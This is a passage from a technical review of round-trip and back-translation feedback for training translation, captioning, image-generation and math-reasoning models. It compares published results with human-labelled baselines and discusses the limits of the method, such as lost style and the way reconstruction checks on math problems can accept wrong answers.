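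A score can rank systems well and still often pick the wrong translation of a single sentence. Suppose every translation from one system is better than the other system's by 0.02, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On any one sentence, the better translation gets the higher score only 56 per cent of the time. Averaged over 200 sentences, the better system gets the higher score 98 per cent of the time. Somers's first question and the LMArena comparison were both about whole systems, but a preference label has to be right about one sentence.

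*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* checks individual preference pairs against human judgments, although its labels came from COMET without a round trip. COMET scored each candidate against a human reference translation, and the higher-scoring candidate became the chosen one. Annotators who didn't know the labels then scored both translations in 200 random English–Spanish pairs. They preferred the chosen translation in 112 pairs and the rejected one in 66, with 22 ties. The chosen translations averaged 74.97 points and the rejected ones 72.79.

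Excluding ties, the COMET labels matched the annotators' choices in 63 per cent of pairs, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This is clearly better than chance but not impressive. In the English–Russian work by Popov and colleagues, native speakers with no training in translation agreed with professional linguists in 68 per cent of cases. Round-trip labels would probably do no better than COMET on similar pairs, because COMET could use a human translation and had no backward model to add errors.

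Training on these labels still helped, even though about a third of them contradict human judgement. In a second blind test, on 200 sentences, annotators rated the resulting model's translations above those of a model that had received only ordinary fine-tuning.

### A direct comparison on pictures and captions

Bahng and colleagues did compare round-trip labels with human ones. They took 7,600 photographs from an existing dataset, with summarised descriptions that fit the 77-token limit of the image generators, and built two sets of pairs:

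- **Caption pairs.** Eleven captioning models described each photograph. Stable Diffusion 3 drew a new picture from each caption, and an image similarity metric called DreamSim compared it with the photograph.
- **Image pairs.** Four image generators each drew three pictures from every description. A captioning model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, described each picture, and SBERT compared its caption with the original description.

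Eleven captions per photograph make 55 possible pairs, or about 418,000 in all, of which 398,000 remained after filtering. Twelve pictures per description make 66 pairs, or about 502,000 in all, of which 468,000 remained. The total is 866,000 pairs from only about 175,000 reconstructions, because each reconstruction's score is used in many comparisons.

They also trained reward models on these labels, under the name CycleReward. A reward model of this kind takes a picture and a text and returns a score for how well they match, without making a round trip. One version learned from the caption pairs, one from the image pairs and one from both. They then took 1,000 random pairs from each of five existing datasets, whose labels they treat as human preferences, and counted how often each method chose the same output. The averages in the last column are recomputed from the other five:

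| Method | RLHF-V (captions) | POVID (captions) | HPDv2 (images) | Pick-a-Pic v2 (images) | ImageRewardDB (images) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.3 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 24.8 | 48.0 |
| Raw round-trip score | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.5 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 58.9 |
| CycleReward, caption pairs | 63.9 | 65.6 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| CycleReward, image pairs | 57.1 | 78.2 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 60.2 | 66.0 |
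| CycleReward, both | 66.5 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 65.8 | 61.3 | 65.0 |

In Bahng and colleagues' figures, the model trained on image pairs has the highest average agreement, at 66.0 per cent, although they write that the combined model does, at 65 per cent. The image-pair model's lead comes entirely from its 78.2 per cent on POVID. Without that dataset, it averages 63.0 per cent and the combined model 65.3, so the combined model is steadier.

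With 1,000 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so raw round-trip labels and GPT-4o (a commercial model from OpenAI) are about equally good on captions. On images GPT-4o appears far worse, but its score of 24.8 per cent is suspicious. Guessing between two pictures would give about 50 per cent, so GPT-4o would have to choose the wrong picture consistently to score that low. It is more likely that ties or unusable answers were counted as disagreements. The table is therefore not good evidence that round trips beat AI judges on images.

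### The same pairs with different labels

Agreement rates don't measure how much a model loses by learning from round-trip labels. For the fairest test of this, Bahng and colleagues started from ImageReward, a reward model that other researchers had trained on 137,000 human comparisons of generated images. They kept its data and network design but replaced the human labels with round-trip ones.

Both models were tested on two benchmarks by counting how often each ranked two outputs in the right order. For GenAI-Bench, people rated how well images match their prompts. For DetailCaps-4870, three AI models scored detailed captions, so high accuracy on it is not evidence of agreement with people.

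| Model | DetailCaps-4870 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, human labels | 50.70 | 56.70 |
| Same data, round-trip labels | 49.96 | 54.58 |
| Raw round-trip score | 56.46 | 52.52 |
| CycleReward, both kinds of pair | 60.50 | 55.52 |
| VQAScore, 11 billion parameters | 50.24 | 64.13 |

Training on human labels gave scores 0.7 points higher on captions and 2.1 points higher on images. The gap is small given that raw round-trip labels contradicted about 45 per cent of the human labels on ImageRewardDB. GenAI-Bench may be a little insensitive to differences between methods, because many of them score within a few points of one another on it.

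CycleReward's lead of almost 10 points over ImageReward on captions is much weaker evidence for round-trip labels, because CycleReward trained on several times as many pairs, with longer texts. Nearly half of those pairs compared captions, while ImageReward trained only on comparisons between images. On the benchmark with human ratings, both are clearly outperformed by VQAScore, which asks a much larger vision-language model whether the picture shows what the text describes.

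### Why a model can be better than its labels

One might expect the raw round-trip score to set an upper limit for a model trained on it. Instead, CycleReward agreed with the five datasets more often in 14 of 15 comparisons. Random errors can explain this. Suppose an error-free round-trip label would match a person's choice with probability $a$, and accidents in the reconstruction flip a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. The labels then match with probability

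$$a' = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon$$

If $a$ is 65.0 per cent, the average for the combined model, then $\varepsilon$ = 0.20 gives 59 per cent, the average for the raw score. So one flipped label in five would be enough to explain the difference. A reward model can't easily learn such flips, because they follow no pattern it could detect in the photograph and caption. Over hundreds of thousands of pairs, the flips mostly cancel out, and the model learns what the labels have in common, such as a preference for captions that mention more of what is in the photograph.

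Once trained, CycleReward compares a text with pictures directly, without relying on a reconstruction. In one example from Bahng and colleagues, a text described a red bird, and the two candidate pictures showed that bird and a blue one. The picture reconstructed from the text was faithful to it, but showed a typical, centred bird whose shape resembled the blue one, so the blue bird received the higher raw score. CycleReward correctly ranked the red bird higher.

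Averaging the raw score over several reconstructions improved it, but it still performed much worse than the reward model. Stable Diffusion 3 may make the same mistake every time it draws a particular caption, whereas a reward model is trained on thousands of other captions where that mistake doesn't occur.

Some of CycleReward's agreement with people may come from BLIP, the network it builds on, rather than from the round-trip labels. BLIP had already learned from a large collection of captioned pictures. Either way, if Stable Diffusion 3 draws some kind of object badly in every picture, the reward model will learn to undervalue captions that mention it.

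### How much the metric and the backward model matter

Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel is of little use, because a bird that has moved slightly to the left would count as almost completely different. Bahng and colleagues tried three metrics that compare features extracted by a neural network instead. LPIPS compares them position by position:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert\, u_l \odot \big(f^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - f^{\,l}_{hw}(x')\big)\big\rVert^2$$

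Here $f^{\,l}_{hw}(x)$ stands for the features of picture $x$ at position $(h, w)$ in layer $l$ of the network, $H_l W_l$ is the number of positions in that layer, and $u_l$ weights the features. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, instead turns each whole picture into one vector, and the similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. DreamSim also compares one vector per picture, but its developers tuned the vectors on people's judgements of which of two pictures looks more like a third. A developer who uses DreamSim therefore still relies indirectly on human labels, as does one who uses BLEURT or COMET.

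The next table has the accuracy of reward models trained with different choices. The first five rows are for models trained on caption pairs and the rest for models trained on image pairs:

| Choice | DetailCaps-4870 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, with Stable Diffusion 3 (the default) | 58.02 | 53.49 |
| CLIP instead of DreamSim | 57.90 | 53.30 |
| LPIPS instead of DreamSim | 53.16 | 52.97 |
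| FLUX Schnell draws the pictures | 56.54 | 53.19 |
| SDXL-Turbo draws the pictures | 56.42 | 54.83 |
| SBERT, with LLaVA-1.5-13B (the default) | 51.74 | 55.20 |
| CLIP instead of SBERT | 49.00 | 54.92 |
| BERTScore instead of SBERT | 47.27 | 55.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B writes the captions | 52.80 | 53.09 |
| InternVL2-26B writes the captions | 57.21 | 54.46 |

DreamSim's advantage over CLIP is too small to matter. LPIPS does worse on captions, probably because a short caption can't specify where everything in a picture goes, so even an image generated from an excellent caption has the objects in different places.

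The largest single gain comes from a better backward model. Using InternVL2-26B to write the captions raises accuracy on DetailCaps by 5.5 points, and Bahng and colleagues conclude that round-trip labels should improve as backward models do. But on the benchmark with human ratings, the same change lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, and accuracy stays between 53.0 and 55.5 for every choice in the table. The evidence for using a stronger backward model therefore comes mainly from DetailCaps, where other AI models provide the scores.

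### Training on the labels

Bahng and colleagues also used the pairs for DPO. They trained Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that answers questions about pictures, on the caption pairs. For comparison, they used VLFeedback, a dataset of 399,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. Higher is better throughout:

| Benchmark | Before training | GPT-4V labels | Round-trip labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCapBench (detailed captions) | 26.47 | 28.03 | 30.63 |
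| LLaVA-W, detailed captions | 61.67 | 69.17 | 70.00 |
| LLaVA-W, conversation | 73.10 | 76.39 | 74.13 |
| LLaVA-W, reasoning | 83.71 | 89.50 | 84.62 |
| MMHal-Bench (avoiding invented content) | 2.99 | 3.32 | 3.11 |
| MME, perception | 1460.2 | 1551.5 | 1485.7 |
| MME, cognition | 368.9 | 396.8 | 386.4 |

Round-trip labels do better on the two captioning benchmarks, and GPT-4V labels do better on the other five, where the gain from round-trip labels is between about a sixth and two thirds as large. Some of this difference comes from the questions rather than the labels, because VLFeedback covers conversation, reasoning and other tasks, while the round-trip pairs contain only requests for captions. Bahng and colleagues were surprised that the round-trip pairs still improved every benchmark.

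For image generation they could compare with human labels. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their image pairs and set it against a version trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, which contains 851,000 human choices, nearly twice as many:

| Benchmark | Before training | Human labels | Round-trip labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 11.49 | 14.59 | 16.55 |
| Colour | 36.98 | 39.12 | 42.35 |
| Complex scenes | 34.49 | 34.69 | 37.75 |
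| Number of objects | 44.81 | 45.88 | 45.24 |
| Shape | 37.48 | 37.39 | 38.83 |
| Texture | 40.39 | 40.66 | 46.67 |
| DrawBench (short prompts) | 28.42 | 30.13 | 30.04 |
| PartiPrompts, simple detail | 7.65 | 7.73 | 7.69 |
| PartiPrompts, fine detail | 7.13 | 7.28 | 7.28 |
| PartiPrompts, complex | 6.37 | 6.45 | 6.51 |

Round-trip labels do better on six benchmarks, human labels do better on three, and one is a tie. Most of the clear wins are in the first six rows, which test whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, with the right colours and textures in the right places. A round trip measures something close to this. The people who labelled Pick-a-Pic chose the picture they preferred, which may often have been the better-looking one, so human labels might well do better on a benchmark of beauty.

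### What people value that a round trip leaves out

The English sentence "Can you send me the report?" can be translated into German as "Kannst du mir den Bericht schicken?" or "Können Sie mir den Bericht schicken?" Both translate back to exactly the original sentence, so their round-trip scores are equal. In a letter to a client, a German reader would strongly prefer the second, because the first addresses the client like a friend.

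This follows from what the score measures. Dual learning used the log-probability that the backward model assigns to the original $x$ when given the output $y$. If that model's probabilities are accurate,

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(x) + \log\frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The last term is the pointwise mutual information between $x$ and $y$, or how much more likely the input becomes once the output is known. Since $\log p(x)$ is the same for every candidate, ranking candidates by this score ranks them by how much they reveal about the input. Bahng and colleagues derive a similar identity for a score that adds up both directions. Tone affects the score only if the backward model needs it to recover the input. The score never rewards brevity by itself, and the reward model trained on caption pairs tended to score longer captions higher.

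Researchers who use round trips acknowledge that the resulting labels can miss qualities people care about. Skorobogat and colleagues list awkward phrasing, the wrong level of formality and missing cultural nuance among the faults that can disappear on the way back. In *M-GATE*, Burkert and colleagues instruct their AI judges not to penalise differences in wording, register or style when the meaning survives. Bahng and colleagues name aesthetics as another such quality, and note that the rival image metrics were trained on prompts from real users, who often asked for artwork.

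Round-trip labels may also miss weaknesses in grammar. Burkert and colleagues also tested whether models could spot errors in sentences that linguists had written to trick them. The GPT-5 models were among the best at round trips but weak on this test. This doesn't prove that their translations were ungrammatical, because spotting an error is a different skill from avoiding one. But a high round-trip score doesn't guarantee a firm grasp of the language.

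It is possible to estimate how much agreement these omissions could cost. Suppose a person's preference is the sum of two independent parts, the information an output preserves and its style, with style weighted by $w$. If the differences between candidates follow bell curves of equal width, a round trip that measured information perfectly would choose the same output as the person with probability

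$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}$$

Round-trip and human labels agree on 85 per cent of pairs if style counts half as much as information, and on 75 per cent if style and information count equally. A better backward model or a better metric of meaning would not raise the 75 per cent figure.

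## How much does training on round-trip feedback improve translation?

In published translation experiments, gains from training on round-trip feedback have ranged from nothing measurable to about 2 points on COMET, a scale on which strong systems score in the high 80s. The round trip may not account for all of these gains, because most of the experiments also used human translations or a strong outside translator, and either could have helped the model without any preference labels.

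### DPO on a small English–German model

Ghassabi and colleagues used source recovery to train Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion parameters. Their texts came from WMT14, a standard collection of English sentences with German translations, and they used these translations in place of a strong translator's output. Gemma translated the German back into English, and the original English became the chosen text. They set the method's BLEU filter to accept every pair, so only the COMET ceiling of 0.7233 excluded any.

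Training took one pass over the data, with $\beta = 0.1$. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of added ones. These are the results for English to German:

| Metric | Before training | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.1572 | 0.1500 | −0.0072 |
| COMET, with a reference | 0.7698 | 0.7810 | +0.0112 |
| CometKiwi, without a reference | 0.7031 | 0.7476 | +0.0445 |
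| METEOR | 0.3861 | 0.3969 | +0.0108 |
| TER (lower is better) | 77.65 | 76.21 | −1.44 |
| chrF++ | 41.93 | 43.82 | +1.89 |

METEOR counts matching words, including related forms. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, here about 77 per 100 words.

The paper's abstract reports a rise in COMET from 0.703 to 0.747, measured with CometKiwi, a version that doesn't use a human translation. The reference-based version of COMET rose by only 0.011, a quarter as much. The two versions have different scales, so their points aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller figure is safer to quote.

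The COMET filter also gives the COMET family some influence over training. It keeps only pairs whose rejected text has a low COMET score, so the model learns to avoid the kind of output that COMET scores low. CometKiwi may then give the model higher scores as a result.

Five of the six metrics improved, including chrF++ and TER, which don't depend on COMET, so the translations probably did get somewhat better. Ghassabi and colleagues consider the fall in BLEU unimportant because a model can choose different words that are equally correct. That may be right, but they report a single training run, without confidence intervals, and nobody who reads German rated the output. Gemma also started as a weak translator. Its chrF++ of 42 for German is well below the 49 that the smaller NLLB model scored for Russian, on different texts, before Attia and Fikri trained it. A model that weak might improve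 with almost any training on translations.

The direction of training is also unclear. If the chosen texts were English, as the paper's formula implies, the English-to-German test measured only a side effect of the training.

The model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, gaokerena's *SFT-hard-27k Gemma3 English→German Benchmark*, only partly clears this up. It describes the experiment as English to German, which would fit if the preferred answers were German, but it doesn't give their language. The page has the DPO model's name, but its text describes a supervised model that learned to produce the preferred answers directly, with the rejected answers kept only for auditing. The supervised model used the same LoRA rank and also trained for one pass, on about 27,000 examples, judging by the name.

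Neither the paper nor the page gives scores for this supervised model. Comparing against it would show how much of the gain came from seeing good translations and how much from the preference labels.

### What the rejected output adds

In source recovery, the chosen text is the original sentence, so a developer could discard the rejected text and train on the original alone, which would be ordinary back-translation. The preference label is worth using only if training with the rejected text improves the model more than training on the original alone.

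Luu, Soroa and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages through Monolingual Data and LLM*, tested this for English to Basque. They worked with whole documents, averaging about 230 Basque words:

1. Have Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, translate 213,056 Basque documents into English.
2. Drop the pairs whose lengths don't match, which leaves about 209,000.
3. Fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 150,000 of them, with the English as input and the original Basque as target.
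4. Have the fine-tuned model translate the English versions of another 50,000 documents into Basque.
5. Train it with DPO on those 50,000, with the original Basque as chosen and the model's own Basque as rejected.

This is the construction that Ghassabi and colleagues used, except that the model had already received supervised training on similar data and no filter removed pairs in which its translation was about as good as the original.

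The supervised stage produced very large gains, and DPO added almost nothing:

| Test set | Metric | Untrained | After supervised training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200, single sentences | BLEU | 5.29 | 18.10 | 18.08 |
| | COMET | 67.45 | 85.82 | 85.74 |
| | BLEURT | 50.56 | 77.25 | 77.23 |
| 101 documents corrected by people | BLEU | 9.64 | 36.71 | 36.42 |
| | COMET | 66.49 | 90.37 | 90.38 |
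| | BLEURT | 52.67 | 81.35 | 81.66 |
| 1,000 documents chosen by CometKiwi | BLEU | 20.51 | 53.53 | 53.62 |
| | COMET | 76.37 | 90.74 | 90.75 |
| | BLEURT | 69.42 | 94.94 | 94.91 |

The document scores overstate how well the trained models translate, because those documents come from the same collection as the training data. On FLORES-200, a fairer test, every metric fell slightly after DPO. The supervised model also beat the 83.70 COMET score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama that had produced its English inputs. This is possible because Llama only had to translate from Basque to produce them, which it does better than translating into Basque.

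Luu and colleagues also read 13 translated documents and counted the errors. They found 25 from the untrained model, 12 from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 7 each from the supervised and DPO versions. The DPO version made one major mistranslation and the supervised version made no major ones. Both left passages in English, which the researchers suspect came from stray English in the Basque documents. Source recovery can't correct this, because the text with the stray English is always the chosen one.

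A pilot experiment gives a more direct comparison of the two kinds of training. Luu and colleagues divided 20,000 examples between supervised training and DPO in five ways. To save time, NLLB supplied the rejected translations. The COMET scores are for the development part of FLORES-200:

| Supervised examples | DPO examples | After supervised training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 80.56 | – |
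| 15,000 | 5,000 | 79.41 | 79.54 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 79.22 | 78.38 |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 76.93 | 77.49 |
| 0 | 20,000 | – | 73.10 |

The final score fell with each shift of examples from supervised training to DPO. DPO alone still seems to have helped, since it scored 73.10, well above the 67.45 that the untrained model scored on other FLORES-200 sentences. This matters for the English–German result because a developer who compares a DPO-trained model only with the untrained one will see an improvement, even though supervised training on the same texts might have achieved much more. The pilot is a somewhat unfair test of DPO, which works best when the rejected outputs come from the model being trained.

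The difference may be partly because a supervised example gives the model more information than a preference pair does. An average Basque document in this collection has about 665 tokens, and supervised training provides a correct answer for every one. A preference pair shows only which of two documents is better. DPO changes the probability of every token in both, but the label doesn't show which sentence was wrong.

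Ghassabi and colleagues blame the lack of filtering for the weak DPO result in Basque. This is plausible, because a fine-tuned model's translation will often be as good as the original. But the two studies' results could differ just as well because of how much training the models had already had. After 150,000 supervised examples, the Basque model had little left to learn from more documents of the same kind, whereas Gemma had received no such training. Neither study trained one model with the filter and another without it, so the cause is still unknown.

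### Rewards for a model that already translates well

The best evidence that round-trip feedback can improve a good translator comes from She and colleagues. They started from Seed-X-7B, one of the strongest open translation models, and trained it with GRPO. The prompts were 1,000 texts in each of 28 languages, and BLEU measured how closely each back-translation matched its original. The languages form 756 translation directions, and the test used 50 sentences for each, or 37,800 in all:

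| Model | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.69 | 84.82 | 65.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.37 | 88.76 | 73.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 30.21 | 89.16 | 75.03 |
| Seed-X-7B | 28.76 | 86.96 | 72.62 |
| Seed-X-7B after round-trip training | 30.31 | 89.09 | 74.57 |

The 2.13-point gain in COMET is more convincing than the English–German gain. The reward was BLEU on reconstructions, so training could not directly exploit COMET or BLEURT, yet both rose by about 2 points. The model also matched DeepSeek-R1, which is many times larger. Uhlig and colleagues gained 1.1 BLEU across 30 languages by scoring translations directly, compared with 1.55 here. The two approaches seem to produce similar gains, though the models and tests differ.

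In a human evaluation by She et al., experts rated translations from English and Chinese into seven languages on a scale from 0 to 4. The trained model averaged 3.67, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o, 3.64 for an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1 and 3.44 for Google Translate. These ratings confirm that the trained model is good, but we can't use them to determine how much the round trips contributed, because She et al. don't report a rating for Seed-X before the training.

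They also collected 7,000 parallel sentences from the development part of Flores-200 "to support our experiments", without explaining how they used them. The test sentences come from the same benchmark. If they trained on the 7,000 sentences, even only as prompts without translations, some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the benchmark's style. If they also used the translations, the method used human labels.

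It is also unclear whether training fixed a few very bad translations or improved every translation a little. Before training, Seed-X had a slightly higher BLEU score than Qwen3-235B but a COMET score 1.8 points lower. Perhaps this is because most of its translations were fine and a few failed outright, for instance by being in the wrong language. If one translation in twenty scored 45 on COMET instead of 88, fixing only those would raise the average by about 2.1 points. She and colleagues report only averages over all 756 translation directions, and 50 sentences per direction would be too few to compare directions reliably.

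A more recent paper, *Learning to Translate by Translating* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), reports a much larger gain. Its 8-billion-parameter model, trained on round trips without any parallel text, improved on the base model by 80.42 per cent. It beat models of over 70 billion parameters on low-resource languages and matched supervised systems on mainstream benchmarks.

The percentage gain is hard to interpret because it depends on how bad the model was at first. By the same measure, the supervised stage in the Basque experiment improved BLEU on FLORES-200 by 242 per cent. The reward in *Learning to Translate by Translating* also combines reconstruction with a separate measure of adequacy (how much of the source's content a translation conveys), and the adequacy measure may account for some of the gain. The match with supervised systems is more informative because it suggests that round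 trips can sometimes make up for missing parallel data.

### The supervised alternative

Supervised back-translation and round-trip rewards are more closely related than they look. Suppose we want the backward model $G$ to assign a high probability to the original text $x$ when it receives the forward model's translation $y$:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim F(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log G(x \mid y)\big]$$

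To find out how training should change the weights, we take the gradient, which has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\nabla \log G(x \mid y)\big]}_{\text{back-translation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log G(x \mid y)\;\nabla \log F(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{round-trip reward}}$$

The back-translation part trains $G$ to recover the original from an imperfect translation. The reward part makes $F$ more likely to produce translations that $G can turn back into the original. If $x$ is English and $y$ is Wolof, back-translation improves Wolof-to-English translation and the reward improves English-to-Wolof translation.

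A developer who wants better translation into Wolof can use back-translation, which starts from Wolof text, or a round-trip reward, which starts from English text. Back-translation gives the model a correct answer for every word, while the reward gives it one number for the whole sentence. Where Wolof text exists, the model should therefore learn faster from back-translation than from a round-trip reward on the same number of sentences.

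Bathla and colleagues tested the back-translation part on its own, with a method called BackTransLLM. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 1,000 human- or machine-translated sentence pairs and 40,000 untranslated sentences in each language. For each translation direction in turn, the model takes one training step on the pairs and then four on untranslated text. In these four steps, it translates a batch of sentences into the other language and learns to reproduce the originals from its translations. Training treats those translations as fixed inputs, which removes the reward part of the gradient.

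They compared this with training on the pairs alone, with ten times as many pairs, and with continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the untranslated text before it trains on the pairs. These are XCOMET scores on Flores-200:

| Training | Into Odia | From Odia | Into Swahili | From Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.81 | 16.96 | 35.05 | 59.20 |
| 1,000 pairs | 30.60 | 40.94 | 35.41 | 56.90 |
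| 10,000 pairs | 37.87 | 47.07 | 45.54 | 58.46 |
| Continued pretraining, 1,000 pairs | 37.22 | 51.14 | 38.38 | 63.90 |
| Back-translation by sampling, 1,000 pairs | 39.04 | 38.87 | 53.18 | 56.15 |
| Back-translation by beam search, 1,000 pairs | 44.39 | 52.01 | 56.82 | 63.40 |

Beam search keeps the five most probable partial translations at each step instead of picking words at random. Its cleaner inputs raised the scores by 3.6 to 13.1 points. With beam search, back-translation beat training on 10,000 pairs in every comparison and lost to continued pretraining only when translating from Swahili on Flores-200, by half a point.

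Human rankings agreed with the metrics. Three annotators, who did not know which system was which, ranked three systems' translations of 110 sentences into Odia and Sanskrit. Back-translation, in its weaker sampled version, had an average rank of 1.70 for Odia, compared with 1.84 for training on 10,000 pairs and 2.46 for training on 1,000. For Sanskrit, the ranks were 1.79, 1.94 and 2.27. Back-translation's lead over training on 10,000 pairs is small, but all three annotators put the systems in this order for both languages.

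The gains are largest when translating into low-resource languages. Across five such languages and two base models, sampled back-translation raised XCOMET scores by 16 to 173 per cent compared with training on 1,000 pairs alone, with a median of 44 per cent. The median gain when translating into English was only 7 per cent, and one base model got worse at translating from Sanskrit.

Most of the Odia text that Bathla and colleagues used was itself a machine translation by Gemini, although they describe the advantage of back-translation as learning from text that a person wrote. The model therefore partly learned Gemini's Odia. This may be why the gain over 1,000 pairs was 31 points on test sentences from the same source and only 14 on Flores-200, whose Odia is a human translation. The Swahili text came from news translations and the web, and the gain into Swahili on Flores-200 was still 21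 points.

Back-translation also took 48 to 72 hours per run on eight GPUs, while the main alternative, continued pretraining, took 12 hours on two, so the comparison is equal in data but not in compute. Back-translation also depends on having at least a few translated sentence pairs. Without any, back-translation by sampling raised the score for translation into Odia only from 20.09 to 23.10 on the in-domain test, but with 100 pairs the score reached 57.66.

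### Where preference training helps

Bathla and colleagues did not compare their method with preference training or round-trip rewards. They decided that round-trip reinforcement learning didn't suit their setting because existing work starts from NLLB rather than a general-purpose model, and because the reward never exposes the model to real text in the target language. The closest comparison is by Attia and Fikri, who found that round-trip rewards performed about as well as back-translation.

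Back-translation requires text in the target language, so a round-trip reward is the natural choice when a developer has none. But a complete lack of text is rarer than a shortage of translations. Many languages with almost no parallel text have newspapers, religious texts or web pages, and 40,000 sentences were enough for large gains in Odia and Swahili. One translator can also translate a hundred sentences in about a day. If a language has some text of its own, a developer should probably try back-translation before building a preference pipeline.

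Preference training is more useful for correcting faults in a model's own output, because supervised training shows the model good translations but never its own bad ones. In the Slovene experiment by Vajda and colleagues, DPO on pairs that included such faults almost eliminated translations that stopped early or were in the wrong language. The gain for Seed-X is another example if it came from repairing a few outright failures. A round-trip score should fall when a translation stops early, since the rest of the original will be missing from the reconstruction, but it can stay high when text is left untranslated.

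Preference training may also be the better choice when the model's own translations are already better than those available to train it, since supervised training can then make the model worse. From Swahili into English, the untrained Llama scored 59.20 on Flores-200, and training on 1,000 or 10,000 human-translated pairs lowered the score. From Hindi into English, Qwen 2.5, another 3-billion-parameter model, fell from 59.35 to 56.00 after training on 1,000 pairs and recovered only to 56.48 with sampled back-translation. Candidate ranking avoids this problem because it chooses among the model's own translations instead of training the model to imitate someone else's style.

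That advantage depends on the model already being good. Bathla and colleagues also trained the small Llama on its own unranked translations. After three rounds, its Swahili translation was worse than before any training, with XCOMET on the in-domain test down from 38.83 to 34.39. Candidate ranking also trains on the model's own output, and only the round-trip score separates the good translations from the bad. When the model is weak, that score often has to come from the same model.

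## Can it work when the output does not determine the input?

A round trip works best on invertible tasks, in which the output determines the input. Translation is nearly invertible, but most tasks people give language models are not. The answer "8", for instance, fits many questions besides the sum that produced it, so the sum can't be reliably recovered from the answer, and a correct answer would score no better than a wrong one.

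Summaries are an intermediate case. A 100-word summary of a 2,000-word article deliberately leaves out most of the article. A round-trip score could still rank several summaries, but it would favour the most detailed one, and a copy of the article would score highest. Open-ended replies are harder still. A model could infer the subject of a poem about autumn, but perhaps not that the user wanted something cheerful for a retirement party.

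Researchers have tried having the backward model reconstruct only part of the input, and have also tried accepting any reconstruction that serves the same function as the original.

### Hiding one number

She and colleagues ask for less. Their method, DuPO, splits the input $x$ into a known part $x_k$ and an unknown part $x_u$, which is unknown only to the backward model:

1. Give the forward model the whole input and sample a candidate $y$.
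2. Remove $x_u$ from the input.
3. Give the backward model $y$ and $x_k$, and ask it for $x_u$.
4. Compare its reply with the real $x_u$.

The reward has the same form as before, but the distance $d$ now covers only the hidden part:

$$r(x, y) \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\, d(x_u,\, G(y, x_k))\big)$$

When the hidden part is a number, $d$ is 0 if the reply matches it and 1 if it doesn't. For example, suppose the problem is to compute $A + B$ with $A = 3$ and $B = 5$, and $B$ is hidden. If the forward model answers 8, the backward model computes 8 − 3 = 5, which matches. If the forward model answers 9, the backward model gets 6, and the reward is low. The check doesn't require knowing the correct sum, because the program compares the reply with $B$, which is given in the original problem.

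A word problem shows where this can go wrong. "A rectangle is 3 metres longer than it is wide, and its area is 40 square metres. How wide is it?" The correct answer is 5. With the 40 hidden, the backward model receives the rest of the problem and a proposed width, and has to find the area:

| Proposed width | Backward calculation | Area | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 8 | 40 | Passes, correctly |
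| 6 | 6 × 9 | 54 | Fails, correctly |
| −8 | −8 × −5 | 40 | Passes, though no rectangle has a negative width |
| 3.65 (rounded) | 3.65 × 10.95 | 40 | Passes if both models read "3 metres longer" as "3 times as long" |

The width −8 passes even if the backward model's arithmetic is perfect, because −8 also satisfies $w(w + 3) = 40$. Hiding the 3 instead wouldn't help, since the length would be −5, which is still 3 more than −8. The width 3.65 passes only because the backward model repeats the forward model's misreading. A backward model that read the sentence correctly would compute 3.65 × 6.65 ≈ 24 and reject the answer. But DuPO uses the same network in both directions.

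### Choosing what to hide

Many numbers are poor choices for the hidden part. Suppose a problem asks how many 40-seat buses 130 pupils need. The answer is 4, but that is also the answer for any number of pupils from 121 to 160, so even the correct answer would rarely lead back to 130.

She and her colleagues choose the number with a program that lists the numbers in each problem and skips those in subscripts, inequality constraints, common exponential bases such as the 2 in $2^n$, and function arguments such as the 3 in $f(3)$. The program replaces each remaining number with a made-up variable name and asks for its value. It produced 1,059,671 backward questions from 318,649 problems, about 3.3 per problem.

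They then sampled 32 answers to each problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had the model try the backward question with each answer. They kept the question only if exactly one of the answers led back to the hidden number. The bus question would usually fail because no answer works reliably. A question also fails if the backward model can guess the hidden number without help, because then every answer works. They repeated the filtering with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and 8 answers per problem.

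Neither round of filtering uses the correct answer, so the answer that survives can be wrong. The filter drops the rectangle question if the sampled widths include both 5 and −8, but if the model misreads the problem every time, 3.65 may be the only width that passes, and the filter keeps it.

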